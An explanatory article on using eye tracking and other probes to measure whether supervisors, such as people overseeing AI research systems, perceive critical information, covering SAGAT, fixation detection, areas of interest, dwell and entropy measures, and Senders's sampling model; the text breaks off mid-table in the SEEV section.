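# Eye-tracking and other attention measures of whether supervisors perceive critical information

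## What does it mean to perceive critical information, and why use an eye tracker to test it?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a system they are responsible for. Pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists and control-room operators need it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to measure it since the late 1980s. Some methods ask people what they know, while others use an eye tracker, a camera system that estimates many times a second where on a display a person's eyes are pointed.

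A gaze record helps answer a narrow question, which is whether a person took in the relevant facts at all. The question matters more as machines take over more of the work. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) quotes the psychologist Christopher Wickens's 2008 observation that the operator of an automated system often does less than before but still has to understand its state in case something goes wrong. People who supervise AI systems doing research are in much the same position. They read logs, dashboards and diffs (listings of what changed in a file) that describe work they did not do. But most of the evidence on looking and awareness comes from aviation, driving, radiology and laboratory monitoring tasks, so conclusions about AI supervision are mostly inferences from those fields.

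### Three levels of awareness

In December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed into the Florida Everglades while its crew dealt with a faulty indicator for the nose landing gear. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew's preoccupation with the indicator distracted them from the instruments and "allowed the descent to go unnoticed" (quoted in the trade magazine AvBuyer, 2024).

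"Unnoticed" can mean several things. Suppose that on an approach to land, the airspeed drifts below the value the crew intended to hold. A pilot may never take in the reading. Or the pilot may take it in but not realise that it is too low for this aircraft at this weight. Or the pilot may realise that it is too low but not foresee that the aircraft will sink short of the runway.

Mica Endsley, whose model of SA is the best known in the field, gives each of these a level. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003) describe the levels in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Level 1 is perception of the important elements in the environment, Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean together, and Level 3 is projection of what will happen next. A supervisor who has perceived the relevant facts therefore has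 perception-level SA (Level 1), whether or not he or she understands them. To test for it, researchers need a list of critical items, the pieces of information they decide in advance that the supervisor must perceive.

The higher levels also affect the first. Jeannot and colleagues present Endsley's definition alongside a 1994 definition by Dominguez and colleagues, in which a person's existing mental picture directs where they look next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who is more likely to glance at a particular sports car if they understand that it could cause a collision. A missing glance can therefore start at Level 2, with someone who did not know that the item mattered. The eye tracker records that the glance is missing, but not why.

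### How often perception is what fails

Level 1 has its own measures partly because nobody can interpret a reading they never took in, so the other two levels depend on it, and partly because failures at this level appear to be common. In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley classified the awareness errors in 143 incidents from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from aviation staff. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) gives their result as 76.3% of errors at Level 1, 20.3% at Level 2 and 3.4% at Level 3. For driving, de Winter and colleagues cite a 2008 review of half a century of safety research, whose author concluded that most crashes happen because drivers "fail to look at the right thing at the right time".

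The aviation figure that people usually quote deserves some caution. Schulz and colleagues applied Endsley's error scheme to 200 consecutive cases from a German reporting system for anaesthesia and critical care. They found an awareness error in 81.5% of cases: perception in 38.0%, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12.0%. The aviation shares count only cases with an awareness error, and on that basis perception accounts for about 47% of the anaesthesia and critical care cases. That is still the largest group, but well below the three quarters in aviation. Schulz and colleagues suggest that training and experience may explain part of the gap, and they also point to a difference in the work. A pilot always has the same instruments, whereas an anaesthetist has to find information and decide which sources are worth having. A supervisor of AI research who chooses which log to open looks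 more like the anaesthetist, but this is an analogy and doesn't justify applying the percentages to AI supervision.

The classification is also less reliable than its precise figures suggest. The two experts in the German study agreed on the level of the error in only 66.9% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. When one error led to another, they coded the more basic one, and this rule itself raises the share of perception errors. Voluntary reports also leave out anything their writers didn't notice or preferred not to report.

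Endsley's scheme also puts five different failures under Level 1, and gaze data help with some far more than others. The cases below come from the German reports. The last column is inferred from what an eye tracker records.

| Type of Level 1 error | Case | What a gaze record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Information not available | Concentrated adrenaline remained in an infusion line, and the handover may not have covered it | Nothing, since there was no display of it to look at |
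| Information hard to detect | A syringe pump showed the wrong drug name in small print | Whether the eyes reached the print, but not whether the person could read it |
| Failure to monitor or observe | An anaesthetist paged through a health record while a surgeon leaned on the infusion lines | Direct evidence that the eyes were elsewhere |
| Misperception | Someone hung a bag of starch solution that looked like saline | A fixation on the bag, which would wrongly suggest that all was well |
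| Memory loss | The anaesthetist in the adrenaline case may have known about the line and forgotten | An earlier fixation, with no sign that the knowledge had gone |

Eye tracking is at its best in the third row.

### Asking operators what they know

Instead of tracking supervisors' eyes, testers can ask them what they perceived. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that systems under test are commonly required to improve situational awareness, but testers have no single standard way to quantify it. The most popular method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). When de Winter and colleagues searched Google Scholar for its full name in August 2018, they found 1,850 papers, compared with 708 for the leading self-rating scale and 367 for the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM).

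SAGAT is a freeze probe. Researchers work out which facts the operator needs and turn them into queries. They run a simulation, stop it at moments the operator cannot easily predict, and blank the screens. The operator answers the queries from memory, and the researchers score the answers against the true state of the simulation. In the airspeed example, the operator would report the current speed for a Level 1 query, judge whether that speed is adequate for a Level 2 query, and predict the speed at the runway threshold for a Level 3 query. Queries can also be nonverbal. In one driving study, participants marked the positions of other cars on a view of the road from above.

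Because the screen is blank, the score depends on memory as well as perception. Leo Gugerty found in 1998 that people lost information about moving objects during the 14 seconds they needed to report it. Someone who perceived a car and forgot it gets the same score as someone who never saw it. The freeze also interrupts the task. Endsley reported in 1995 that neither the interruption nor the length of the delay made much difference to SAGAT scores, but McGowan and Banbury found in 2004 that people performed the task worse with freezes than without. De Winter and colleagues, who collect these findings, add that the method takes few samples. In their example, a 25-minute task has three freezes. If each freeze includes the same query, a person can score only zero, one, two or three on that item, and the researcher learns nothing about the minutes between freezes.

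The method has two further problems when used to study supervision. First, participants who know that questions are coming may try to memorise the display. Endsley counts this in the method's favour because it helps recall, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a supervisor would have noticed an item on an ordinary day. Second, the method can underrate people who sensibly rely on their equipment to store information. In a planning study by Walker and colleagues (2009), SAGAT scores fell as the teams got richer communication media, and Neville Stanton and colleagues later explained that people remember less when the equipment holds the information for them. By the same reasoning, someone who supervises through a searchable log could do badly on a freeze probe and still be well informed whenever the log is open.

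SPAM is a real-time probe that leaves the display on. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when the work allows, and answers with everything still in view. Because operators can look up the answer, most of them get it right, so the researcher mainly measures how long they take. A quick answer suggests that the operator already knew the fact or knew where to find it. The delay before accepting the question is a rough index of workload. SPAM avoids the blank screen and the burden on memory, but it adds a second task. It also affects where operators look, because a question about airspeed prompts the pilot to check the airspeed indicator. The researcher then can't tell whether the pilot would have checked it unprompted.

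An eye tracker records continuously, without stopping the task or requiring the operator to put anything into words. For these reasons, de Winter and colleagues propose it as an alternative to SAGAT, whose validity is disputed. The eye tracker produces an attention trace, a record of where a person was probably directing their attention.

Such a trace can be useful even to people who distrust the concept of situation awareness. John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept can lead to circular explanations, in which an analyst infers a loss of awareness from an error and then cites that loss as the error's cause. Sidney Dekker objects that analysts who already know the outcome decide which facts the operator ought to have known. Neither objection applies to a statement such as "the pilot did not look at the airspeed indicator for 20 seconds", which is true or false however one defines awareness.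 Researchers can also reduce the influence of hindsight by fixing the critical items before the session, although someone still has to decide what counts as critical.

### What the eye takes in

Where people look can serve as evidence of what they perceive because human vision is sharp only in a small area. The fovea, a pit near the centre of the retina, covers roughly two degrees of the visual field, or about two centimetres on a monitor 60 centimetres away. People therefore have to move their eyes to see the detail of a full screen.

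The eyes move across a screen in jumps. A fixation is a pause, typically a few tenths of a second long, during which the eye takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump to the next fixation. It lasts a few hundredths of a second, and vision is greatly reduced during it. At around three fixations a second, a person makes about 1,800 fixations in ten minutes in front of a screen. Researchers match each fixation to an area of interest (AOI), a region of the display such as one dial or one block of code, to get a list of what the person looked at, when, and for how long.

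Peripheral vision, meaning everything outside the central region, picks up movement and sudden changes well, which is why a flashing warning can catch someone who is looking elsewhere. It is poor at fine detail, especially where other shapes crowd around the target. A pilot may be able to tell from the corner of the eye that a large needle has swung to the wrong side of a dial, but could not read a six-digit number in a dense table that way. How much a person can perceive without fixating therefore depends on the display.

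Attention can also move while the eyes stay still, which psychologists call covert attention. In experiments that Michael Posner and colleagues published around 1980, observers kept their eyes on a central point while a cue indicated where a target would probably appear. They responded faster when the target appeared in the cued place. In ordinary viewing, attention and gaze usually move together, since attention tends to shift to the next place the eyes will land just before they move. But an eye tracker records only the eyes, and a supervisor looking at a log entry may be thinking about the line above it or about something unrelated.

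### The eye-mind hypothesis

Researchers link gaze to thought through an assumption called the eye-mind hypothesis. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed it in 1980 as part of a theory of reading, and in their version the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. De Winter and colleagues use a looser form, in which the direction of gaze correlates strongly with cognitive activity. The strict version would let a researcher measure processing time by the duration of a fixation, whereas the looser one only indicates what people are probably thinking about. The looser version is safer for control panels and dashboards, because someone can glance at one number and keep working out its meaning while looking at the next.

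Gaze can test Level 1 SA only as far as this hypothesis holds, and the hypothesis can fail in two ways. Let *p* be the probability that a person perceives an item they have fixated, and *q* the probability that they perceive an item they have not fixated. Ideally, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Looked-but-failed-to-see errors, in which people miss something they looked directly at, lower *p*. Peripheral vision, alarms and remarks from colleagues raise *q*. If *p* and *q* were equal, the gaze record would carry no information about perception.

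For small text on a crowded screen, *q* should be close to zero unless the supervisor learns the fact some other way, but *p* is much harder to estimate. If, for illustration, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, supervisors would miss 95 of every 100 critical items they never fixated and 20 of every 100 they did fixate. A missing fixation would then be good evidence that a supervisor did not perceive the item, and a fixation would be weaker evidence that the supervisor did.

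## How are eye recordings turned into fixations, dwell times and scan patterns?

An eye tracker produces a list of times and screen positions. Most trackers film the pupil and the reflection of a light on the cornea. After a calibration in which the person looks at targets in known places, software calculates the gaze position from these two features. A tracker running at 60 hertz records 3,600 positions a minute, and one running at 500 hertz records 30,000. Researchers group these samples into fixations, assign each fixation to an area of interest (AOI), and merge consecutive fixations on the same area into one visit. They then calculate measures from the resulting list. Researchers choose the settings for each step, and their choices can determine whether the record contains a look at a critical item.

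### Finding the fixations

The velocity-threshold method (I-VT) relies on the eye moving much faster in a saccade than in a fixation. Software calculates the eye's speed by dividing the angle between consecutive gaze samples by the time between them. It labels samples above a threshold speed as part of a saccade and the rest as part of a fixation. It then joins neighbouring fixation samples into a single fixation, places it at their average position, and usually drops fixations that are implausibly short.

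Velocity thresholds vary a lot. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, a study of chatbot layouts, used 30 degrees per second and discarded fixations under 60 milliseconds. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, used 100 degrees per second for airline pilots in a simulator. *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments* used about 150 degrees per second for people walking around.

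For example, if a 60-hertz tracker records a jump of 0.8 degrees between two samples, the speed is 0.8 × 60 = 48 degrees per second. The software ends one fixation and starts another if its threshold is 30 degrees per second, but records a single fixation if the threshold is 100. The jump might be a small eye movement or noise. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* shows that a higher threshold correctly labels more fixation samples but also mislabels more saccade samples as fixations.

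The dispersion-threshold method (I-DT) groups samples that stay close together into fixations. In the original version, the software takes a short window of samples and adds their horizontal spread to their vertical spread. It extends the window until the sum exceeds a threshold, then ends the fixation and starts a new window. *The impact of presentation modes on mental rotation processing* used a threshold of 2 degrees and a minimum duration of 100 milliseconds. *Introducing the kollaR package* describes a variant that measures each sample's distance from the centre of the group, with a recommended limit of 1 degree. The two thresholds are not interchangeable, because samples within 1 degree of the centre can be up to 2 degrees apart.

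*Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms* (Nir and Deouell, 2026) compared seven detection methods with two experts' hand labels of recordings of people viewing pictures. It used a velocity threshold of 45 degrees per second, a dispersion threshold of 2.7 degrees and a minimum fixation of 55 milliseconds. Of the fixations the experts marked, 28% contained movement faster than 45 degrees per second, so the velocity method could split them. And 21% of the saccades covered less than 2.7 degrees, so the dispersion method could miss them and merge the fixations on either side.

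The velocity method placed the start of a fixation within about 40 milliseconds of one expert's mark in 92% of cases, compared with 39% for the dispersion method and 96% for the other expert. But when Nir and Deouell repeated the comparison on recordings from a different tracker, the dispersion methods did better than the simple velocity methods on most measures. A method by Ralf Engbert and colleagues, which sets the velocity threshold separately for each recording, did well on both sets. Researchers therefore can't choose a method just because it did best on someone else's data.

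The way fixations are detected affects some measures more than others. Splitting one long fixation on a dashboard into two doubles the fixation count and roughly halves the average duration, but hardly changes the total time on the dashboard. Data quality can also create false differences between groups. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, give the example of infants, whose recordings are noisier and have more gaps than those of older children. A difference in fixation duration between the age groups may come entirely from the recordings, not from how the children look at things.

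### Assigning fixations to areas

Once the software has a position for each fixation, it checks which area contains that position. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to define an area. A researcher can draw its outline, or mark a point at the centre of each object and assign every fixation to the nearest point. The second is easier for other researchers to reproduce because it needs no hand-drawn shapes.

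The rule for deciding whether someone looked at an object also affects the results. Seeliger, Merz and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effect of Visual Cues on Eye Gaze*, counted a fixation towards an object if any of its samples touched the object, a looser test than using the fixation's average position. Jeelani, Asadi and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Mapping of Gaze Fixations Using Instance Segmentation*, studied how people look at hazards on a road construction site. They traced each hazard's outline because a rectangle around a cable also contains a lot of background. They also required the gaze to stay on the hazard for 280 milliseconds, citing this as the average length of a fixation in visual search. Using an average as the minimum excludes many real but shorter fixations.

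The tracker's inaccuracy limits how small an area of interest can be. Inaccuracy is the angle between the recorded gaze direction and the true one, and researchers estimate it by asking the person to look at known targets after calibration. Niehorster and colleagues put it at about 0.5 degrees for ordinary video-based laboratory trackers, or about half a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. In one of their own studies, wearable trackers were off by 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. Participants sat 1.5 metres from each other, and at that distance a partner's eyes and mouth are less than 3 degrees apart. The team therefore did not distinguish looks at the eyes from looks at the mouth, and counted any look at the face as eye contact.

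Hooge and colleagues cite a recommended minimum size of 1 to 1.5 degrees for an area of interest (AOI), even with an accurate tracker. Another recommendation is 3.2 degrees, which is supposed to capture 80% of the fixations that belong to the AOI. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because it assumes that people look evenly all over an object, when they tend to look near its centre. They advise extending the AOI beyond the object by at least the tracker's inaccuracy.

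These limits are tight for studying logs. On a 27-inch monitor with 1,080 rows of pixels, viewed from 65 centimetres, a line of text 20 pixels high takes up about half a degree. An area of 1 to 1.5 degrees therefore covers two or three lines, and an error of half a degree can move a fixation to the line above or below.

With coarse areas, a researcher can't tell which part of a display someone is looking at. Zaal and colleagues calibrated the tracker once for their whole study and not for each pilot, so they had to treat each display as a single area. They could tell that a pilot was looking at the primary flight display, but not whether the pilot was looking at the airspeed or the altitude.

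Larger areas of interest are safer when objects are far apart, but on a crowded screen they overlap or include fixations on neighbouring objects. To decide how large an area should be, Hooge and colleagues suggest that an observer follow the tip of a pen as it moves away from the object and say when the object is no longer recognisable. They also recommend repeating the analysis with slightly different areas, to check whether a small change in the outlines reverses the conclusion.

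### Noise and missing samples

Imprecision is how much the recorded position varies while the eye is still. Niehorster and colleagues give several measures of it, including the root mean square of the distances between successive samples:

RMS = √( Σ [(x(i+1) − x(i))² + (y(i+1) − y(i))²] / (n − 1) )

Here x and y are the gaze coordinates and n is the number of samples. Inaccuracy tends to put a fixation in the wrong place, while imprecision makes the fixation harder to detect.

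Trackers also lose the eye altogether when people blink, turn away or move out of range. The share of lost data is

data loss = 1 − valid samples / (recording time × sampling frequency)

A 60-second recording at 60 hertz should contain 3,600 samples. If only 3,240 are valid, 10% of the data is lost. Blinks alone can account for a loss of up to about 10%, according to Niehorster and colleagues. Other losses depend on the person and the equipment. Zaal and colleagues had to exclude 2 of their 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses.

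Lost samples make people seem to spend less time looking at an area than they did. *Implementing mobile eye tracking in psychological research* recommends dividing the time spent looking at an area by the amount of valid data instead of the length of the recording. This works if the losses are spread evenly. If the tracker loses the eyes whenever someone looks at the bottom of the screen, a panel there will still seem neglected. A researcher should therefore check whether the tracker was working while a critical item was on display before concluding that a supervisor never looked at it.

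### The measures and their usual interpretation

The definitions below draw on *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023), *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014), and work by Seeliger and colleagues.

| Measure | Calculation | What researchers take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Percent dwell time | Time in the area as a share of all recorded time | How the person divided attention between areas |
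| Dwell per visit | Time in the area divided by the number of visits | How long the information took to read or work out |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the start of the task, or from the item's appearance, to the first fixation on it | How quickly the item attracted attention |
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area | How important or noticeable the area was |
| Neglect latency | Time from leaving the area to the next look at it | How out of date the person's information may have become |
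| Fixation after an event | Whether, and how soon, the person looked at the area after a change there | Whether the person checked the change |
| Explore/exploit ratio | Saccades plus short fixations (around 100 ms), compared with fixations over 240 ms | Whether the person was searching or processing something in depth |

Several of these measures are ambiguous. Glaholt reports that expert pilots tend to make shorter visits to their instruments than novices, which suggests that experts read them more efficiently, but a short visit can also be careless. A high fixation count on one area may mean that the area matters to the person, while a high count across the whole display can indicate inefficient search. Fixation count and duration also depend on each other, since a person can fit more short fixations into a minute.

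Percent dwell time has two versions. Mumaw and Billman divide the time spent looking at an area by the total task time, whereas Glaholt divides it by the time spent looking at all the defined areas together. The results differ if the person often looks outside those areas.

The explore/exploit ratio is especially sensitive to fixation detection. A fixation of 250 milliseconds counts as exploiting. If noise splits it in half, the software records two short fixations with a saccade between them, and all three count as exploring.

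Neglect latency can be measured only if someone looks at an area at least twice, so a person who glances at it once and never returns has no neglect latency for it. In one of Zaal and colleagues' tasks, the captain asked for a flap setting too early and the pilot was supposed to wait. Some pilots who failed had neglect latencies close to zero because they moved the flap lever straight away, which ended the measurement before a long gap could build up.

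### A worked example

Suppose that two supervisors, Ana and Ben, each spend 80 seconds watching an AI system run an experiment. The example is invented. Their screen shows a log (L), a diff (D) and a panel of metrics (M). Every visit to the log or the diff lasts 4 seconds and every visit to the metrics lasts 3, and the time taken by saccades is left out. They make these visits:

Ana: L M D M L D L D L D L D L D L M D M L D L

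Ben: L D L M D L D M L D L M D L D M L D L D L

| Area | Visits (each person) | Total time | Percent dwell time | Ana's longest neglect latency | Ben's longest neglect latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 9 | 36 s | 45% | 10 s | 7 s |
| Diff | 8 | 32 s | 40% | 7 s | 7 s |
| Metrics | 4 | 12 s | 15% | 44 s | 12 s |

Both supervisors spend 15% of their time looking at the metrics panel, in four visits of equal length. But Ana looks away at 14 seconds and doesn't look back until 58. Suppose a warning appears on the panel at 20 seconds and disappears at 50. Ben looks at the panel 7 seconds after the warning appears and again before it disappears, while Ana doesn't look back until it has gone.

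Percent dwell time can't distinguish the two because it adds up all the looks and ignores when they happened. Mumaw and Billman make the same point about pilots, and recommend also checking whether a pilot looked at a particular indicator after it changed. Other summaries of the example are misleading because they make Ana seem quicker than Ben. Ana first looks at the metrics at 4 seconds, and Ben at 12. Ana's three neglect latencies for the metrics are 4, 44 and 4 seconds, with a median of 4, whereas all of Ben's are 12. Only the longest gap and the response to the warning show Ana's lapse.

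### Transitions and scan paths

A transition matrix summarises the order of visits. Each row shows where a person went next after leaving an area. To fill it in, the researcher counts the 20 moves between the 21 visits, then divides each count by the total for its row. Ana and Ben have the same matrix:

| From | To log | To diff | To metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | – | 6 (0.75) | 2 (0.25) |
| Diff | 6 (0.75) | – | 2 (0.25) |
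| Metrics | 2 (0.50) | 2 (0.50) | – |

The diagonal is empty because consecutive fixations on the same area count as one visit. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues counted how often pilots looked from one instrument to another and suggested placing closely linked instruments together. Glaholt credits this work with the T-shaped layout of the main instruments in most Western aircraft.

The matrix covers only pairs of visits. Researchers can extend it by asking where people look after a particular sequence of two or three visits, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly, leaving few observations of each. With eight areas, there are 56 possible moves from one area to another and 392 possible sequences of three visits. Glaholt describes a long dispute over whether pilots follow longer patterns or just look at some instruments more often than others. The question is harder to settle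 when a pilot switches between patterns as the task changes, because averaging mixes the patterns together.

Researchers can also compare two complete scan paths by edit distance (Levenshtein distance). They write each path as a string of letters and count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For example, MLDLDLD becomes LDLDLDM in two edits, by deleting the M at the start and adding one at the end. Dividing the distance by the length of the string, here seven, makes paths of similar length easier to compare.

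Edit distance helps show whether a trainee's path resembles an expert's, but it also gives little information about timing. In the example, moving the look at the metrics from the start of the path to the end counts as two edits, however long the path is. Edit distance leaves out visit lengths too, unless the researcher writes one letter per second instead of one per visit.

### Entropy

Entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses how unpredictable a scan is as a single number, in bits. Stationary entropy measures how evenly the visits are spread over the areas:

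H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of visits that go to area i. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

H = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(j|i) is the probability of going to area j after area i, taken from the transition matrix.

In the example, 8 of the 20 moves start from the log, 8 from the diff and 4 from the metrics, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last visit isn't counted because no move follows it. Stationary entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.52 bits. The maximum for three areas is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the visits are spread quite evenly. Using shares of dwell time instead of visits would give 1.46 bits, so a researcher needs to report which shares they used.

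For transition entropy, the log and diff rows each contain probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.81 bits. The metrics row is an even split, which gives 1 bit. The weighted total is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.85 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, because the gaze always has two places to go next. Ana and Ben have identical values for both entropies, so neither entropy shows the 44-second gap.

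The two formulas can also give very different results for the same scan. Someone who cycles through the log, diff and metrics panels in a fixed order has the maximum stationary entropy but zero transition entropy. Someone who picks the next panel at random has the maximum for both, and someone who stares at one panel has zero for both.

Researchers have interpreted high entropy in two ways. It can mean that the person is monitoring everything without getting stuck on one display, or that an orderly routine has broken down. The cockpit studies that Glaholt reviews support both interpretations. In a 1980 study of simulated landings, entropy rose steadily as the pilots' workload increased, which looks like growing disorder. In two later studies, it rose after an instrument failed, which could also be disorder or could be the pilots looking around to find out what was wrong.

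Other results favour the positive reading. A 1994 study found that experienced pilots had more varied scan patterns than students did. In another set of studies, novices started with a low entropy rate, which is entropy divided by the duration of the sequence, and reached the experts' level during training. Entropy rate also tends to fall under high workload, whereas entropy tends to rise. This may be partly because visits get longer under load. If Ana made the same visits at half the speed, her entropy would stay the same and her entropy rate would halve. Glaholt also suggests that the studies may disagree because they created workload in different ways.

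Whether an even spread is desirable depends on how much each area matters and how fast it changes. If the diff is finished and the metrics are still changing, a supervisor who keeps returning to the metrics will have a lower stationary entropy than one who divides visits equally, and may well be supervising better.

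## How do researchers decide what an operator should have looked at, and how often?

Before a researcher can show that Ana, in the example above, didn't look at the metrics panel often enough, they have to decide how often she should have looked. They can't decide this just by recording how often operators usually look. In their cockpit studies, Fitts and colleagues used the number of times pilots looked at an instrument during landings as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied monitoring, later suggested that the pilots might instead have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) note in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* that nobody could test this because Fitts's team did not record what the instruments showed.

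### Senders's sampling rule

John Senders, an early human-factors researcher, borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering as a standard for how often an operator should look. The theorem applies to a signal that contains no frequency above some limit W, called its bandwidth. Anyone who reads such a signal at regular intervals, more than 2W times a second, can reconstruct the whole signal, including what it did between readings. For example, if a pointer swings out and back once every two seconds, someone who looks once every two seconds finds it in the same place each time and may conclude that it is standing still. They need to look more than twice during each full swing to follow it.

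Senders reasoned that an ideal operator would look at each dial about 2W times a second. If each look lasts D seconds, the dial takes up this share of the operator's time:

T = 2WD

Adding the shares for all the dials gives the total load. If the total exceeds 1, the operator can't keep up.

His best-known case has six dials, with bandwidths of 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 hertz. These add up to 1.20 hertz, so the operator needs 2.4 looks a second. That leaves about 0.42 seconds for each look, including the time to move the eyes. The operator needs to look at the fastest dial about once a second and the slowest about once every 17 seconds. If each look took 0.3 seconds, the operator would be busy 72% of the time.

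The rule assumes that the operator wants to know where every pointer is at every moment. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, acknowledged that most operators in practice only check whether a reading is within limits. The right rate for them also depends on how far away the limit is relative to the pointer's usual swing. A fast pointer that never comes near its limit needs few looks. The rate also falls from 2W to W if the operator can read a pointer's speed as well as its position at a glance.

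### The dial experiments

Senders first tested the rule with four dials. Five students watched the dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, not far from the theoretical 2W.

The six-dial experiments used five high school students. Each pointer followed a sum of many sine waves, so its movement appeared random. Senders and colleagues gave the students about ten hours of practice and then filmed their eyes at 12 frames a second for roughly 11 minutes each. In the main experiment, the fastest dial failed during one student's recording and the camera ran at the wrong speed during another's. The results therefore come from three students and about 4,000 fixations.

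Eisma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 86 university students and a 2,000-hertz eye tracker. Each student practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, then watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The students pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line in either direction. Each video used Senders's six bandwidths but arranged the dials differently.

The table compares the looks per second that the rule requires with those in the two experiments. The replication column comes from the fitted line 0.20 + 0.64W, which *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) reports for the same data.

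| Bandwidth (Hz) | Required (2W) | Senders's students, as counted | Senders's students, corrected | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| All six | 2.40 | 2.02 | 2.63 | 1.97 |

Both groups looked more often at faster dials, as the rule predicts, but they did not vary how often they looked enough. They looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as necessary and did not look at the fastest dial often enough.

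The size of the shortfall depends on how one counts looks. If a student looks at the same dial twice in a row, the film shows a single long look. Senders corrected for this by assuming that students chose each dial at random, in proportion to its bandwidth. The fastest dial has 40% of the total bandwidth, so 40% of the looks at it would be followed immediately by another, and he divided its count by 0.6. With this correction, looks increased by 1.34 for each extra hertz of bandwidth, compared with about 0.6 without it and 2 under the rule. But the replication shows that people don't choose at random, so the correction is only approximate.

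Senders suggested that people may look at slow dials too often because they forget. If 17 seconds pass between looks, the observer becomes less sure of where the pointer was at the last look, as well as where it is now. He also thought the pointers may have been more predictable than truly random ones and may not all have swung equally far.

### What else draws the eyes

The arrangement of the dials mattered too. In the replication, looks increased by 1.00 for each extra hertz when the fast dials were in the middle, but by only 0.44 in the layout that required the longest eye movements, with the fastest dial in a corner. As Eisma points out, Senders never reported how he arranged his dials, so layout could also explain some of his results.

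The students also responded to the pointers' current position and movement. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. A fast-moving pointer attracted looks whether it was approaching the line or leaving it. Although Senders had insisted on long training, students with almost no practice distributed their looks much as his trained participants had. Eisma concludes that they probably noticed movement in peripheral vision and didn't need to learn which dials were fast. A log or a table of numbers gives a supervisor fewer such cues, so a similar result there is far from certain.

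Senders had expected people to take an instrument's last reading into account when deciding how soon to check it again. He compared the observer to someone with a book beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. How soon that person should look up depends on how close the infant was to the water at the last look, which way it was heading and how active it is. In his conditional sampling models, the observer looks again when the probability that a pointer is past its limit gets high enough.

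To calculate that probability, let y be the last reading, measured from the pointer's average position, and let σ be the standard deviation of its movement. After τ seconds without a look, the expected position is ρy and the uncertainty around it is σ√(1 − ρ²), where

ρ = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

ρ starts at 1, when the last reading is exact, and falls towards zero as that reading goes out of date. Eisma gives the example of a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz and a standard deviation of 100 degrees. It was last seen at 70 degrees, and its limit is 100 degrees. After 0.1 seconds, its expected position is 68.9 degrees, the uncertainty is 17.3 degrees, and the chance that it is past its limit is 3.6%. This chance peaks at about 24% after 0.47 seconds.

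If the observer accepts a 10% risk, the same formulas give a deadline of about 0.15 seconds for the next look. That is shorter than most fixations, so the observer should keep watching. If the pointer had been at zero, the observer could have waited about 0.53 seconds before looking again. A fixed rate of 2W would give the same deadline in both cases. To judge a single gap in a gaze record, a researcher therefore needs to know what the display showed when the person last looked.

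### The SEEV model

Cockpits and control rooms contain much more than dials with known bandwidths. Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look in such places. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something stands out, for example by flashing. Effort is the eye or head movement needed to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and it takes the place of bandwidth. Value is how much the information matters to the task, including the cost of missing it. In a common form of the model, the tendency to look at an area is

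P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

The capital letters are the area's ratings on the four factors, and the small letters are weights that set how much each factor counts. Effort has a minus sign because people avoid long eye movements.

Suppose a researcher rates a supervisor's three panels on a scale from 0 to 3 and sets every weight to 1.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Predicted share of attention |
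|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
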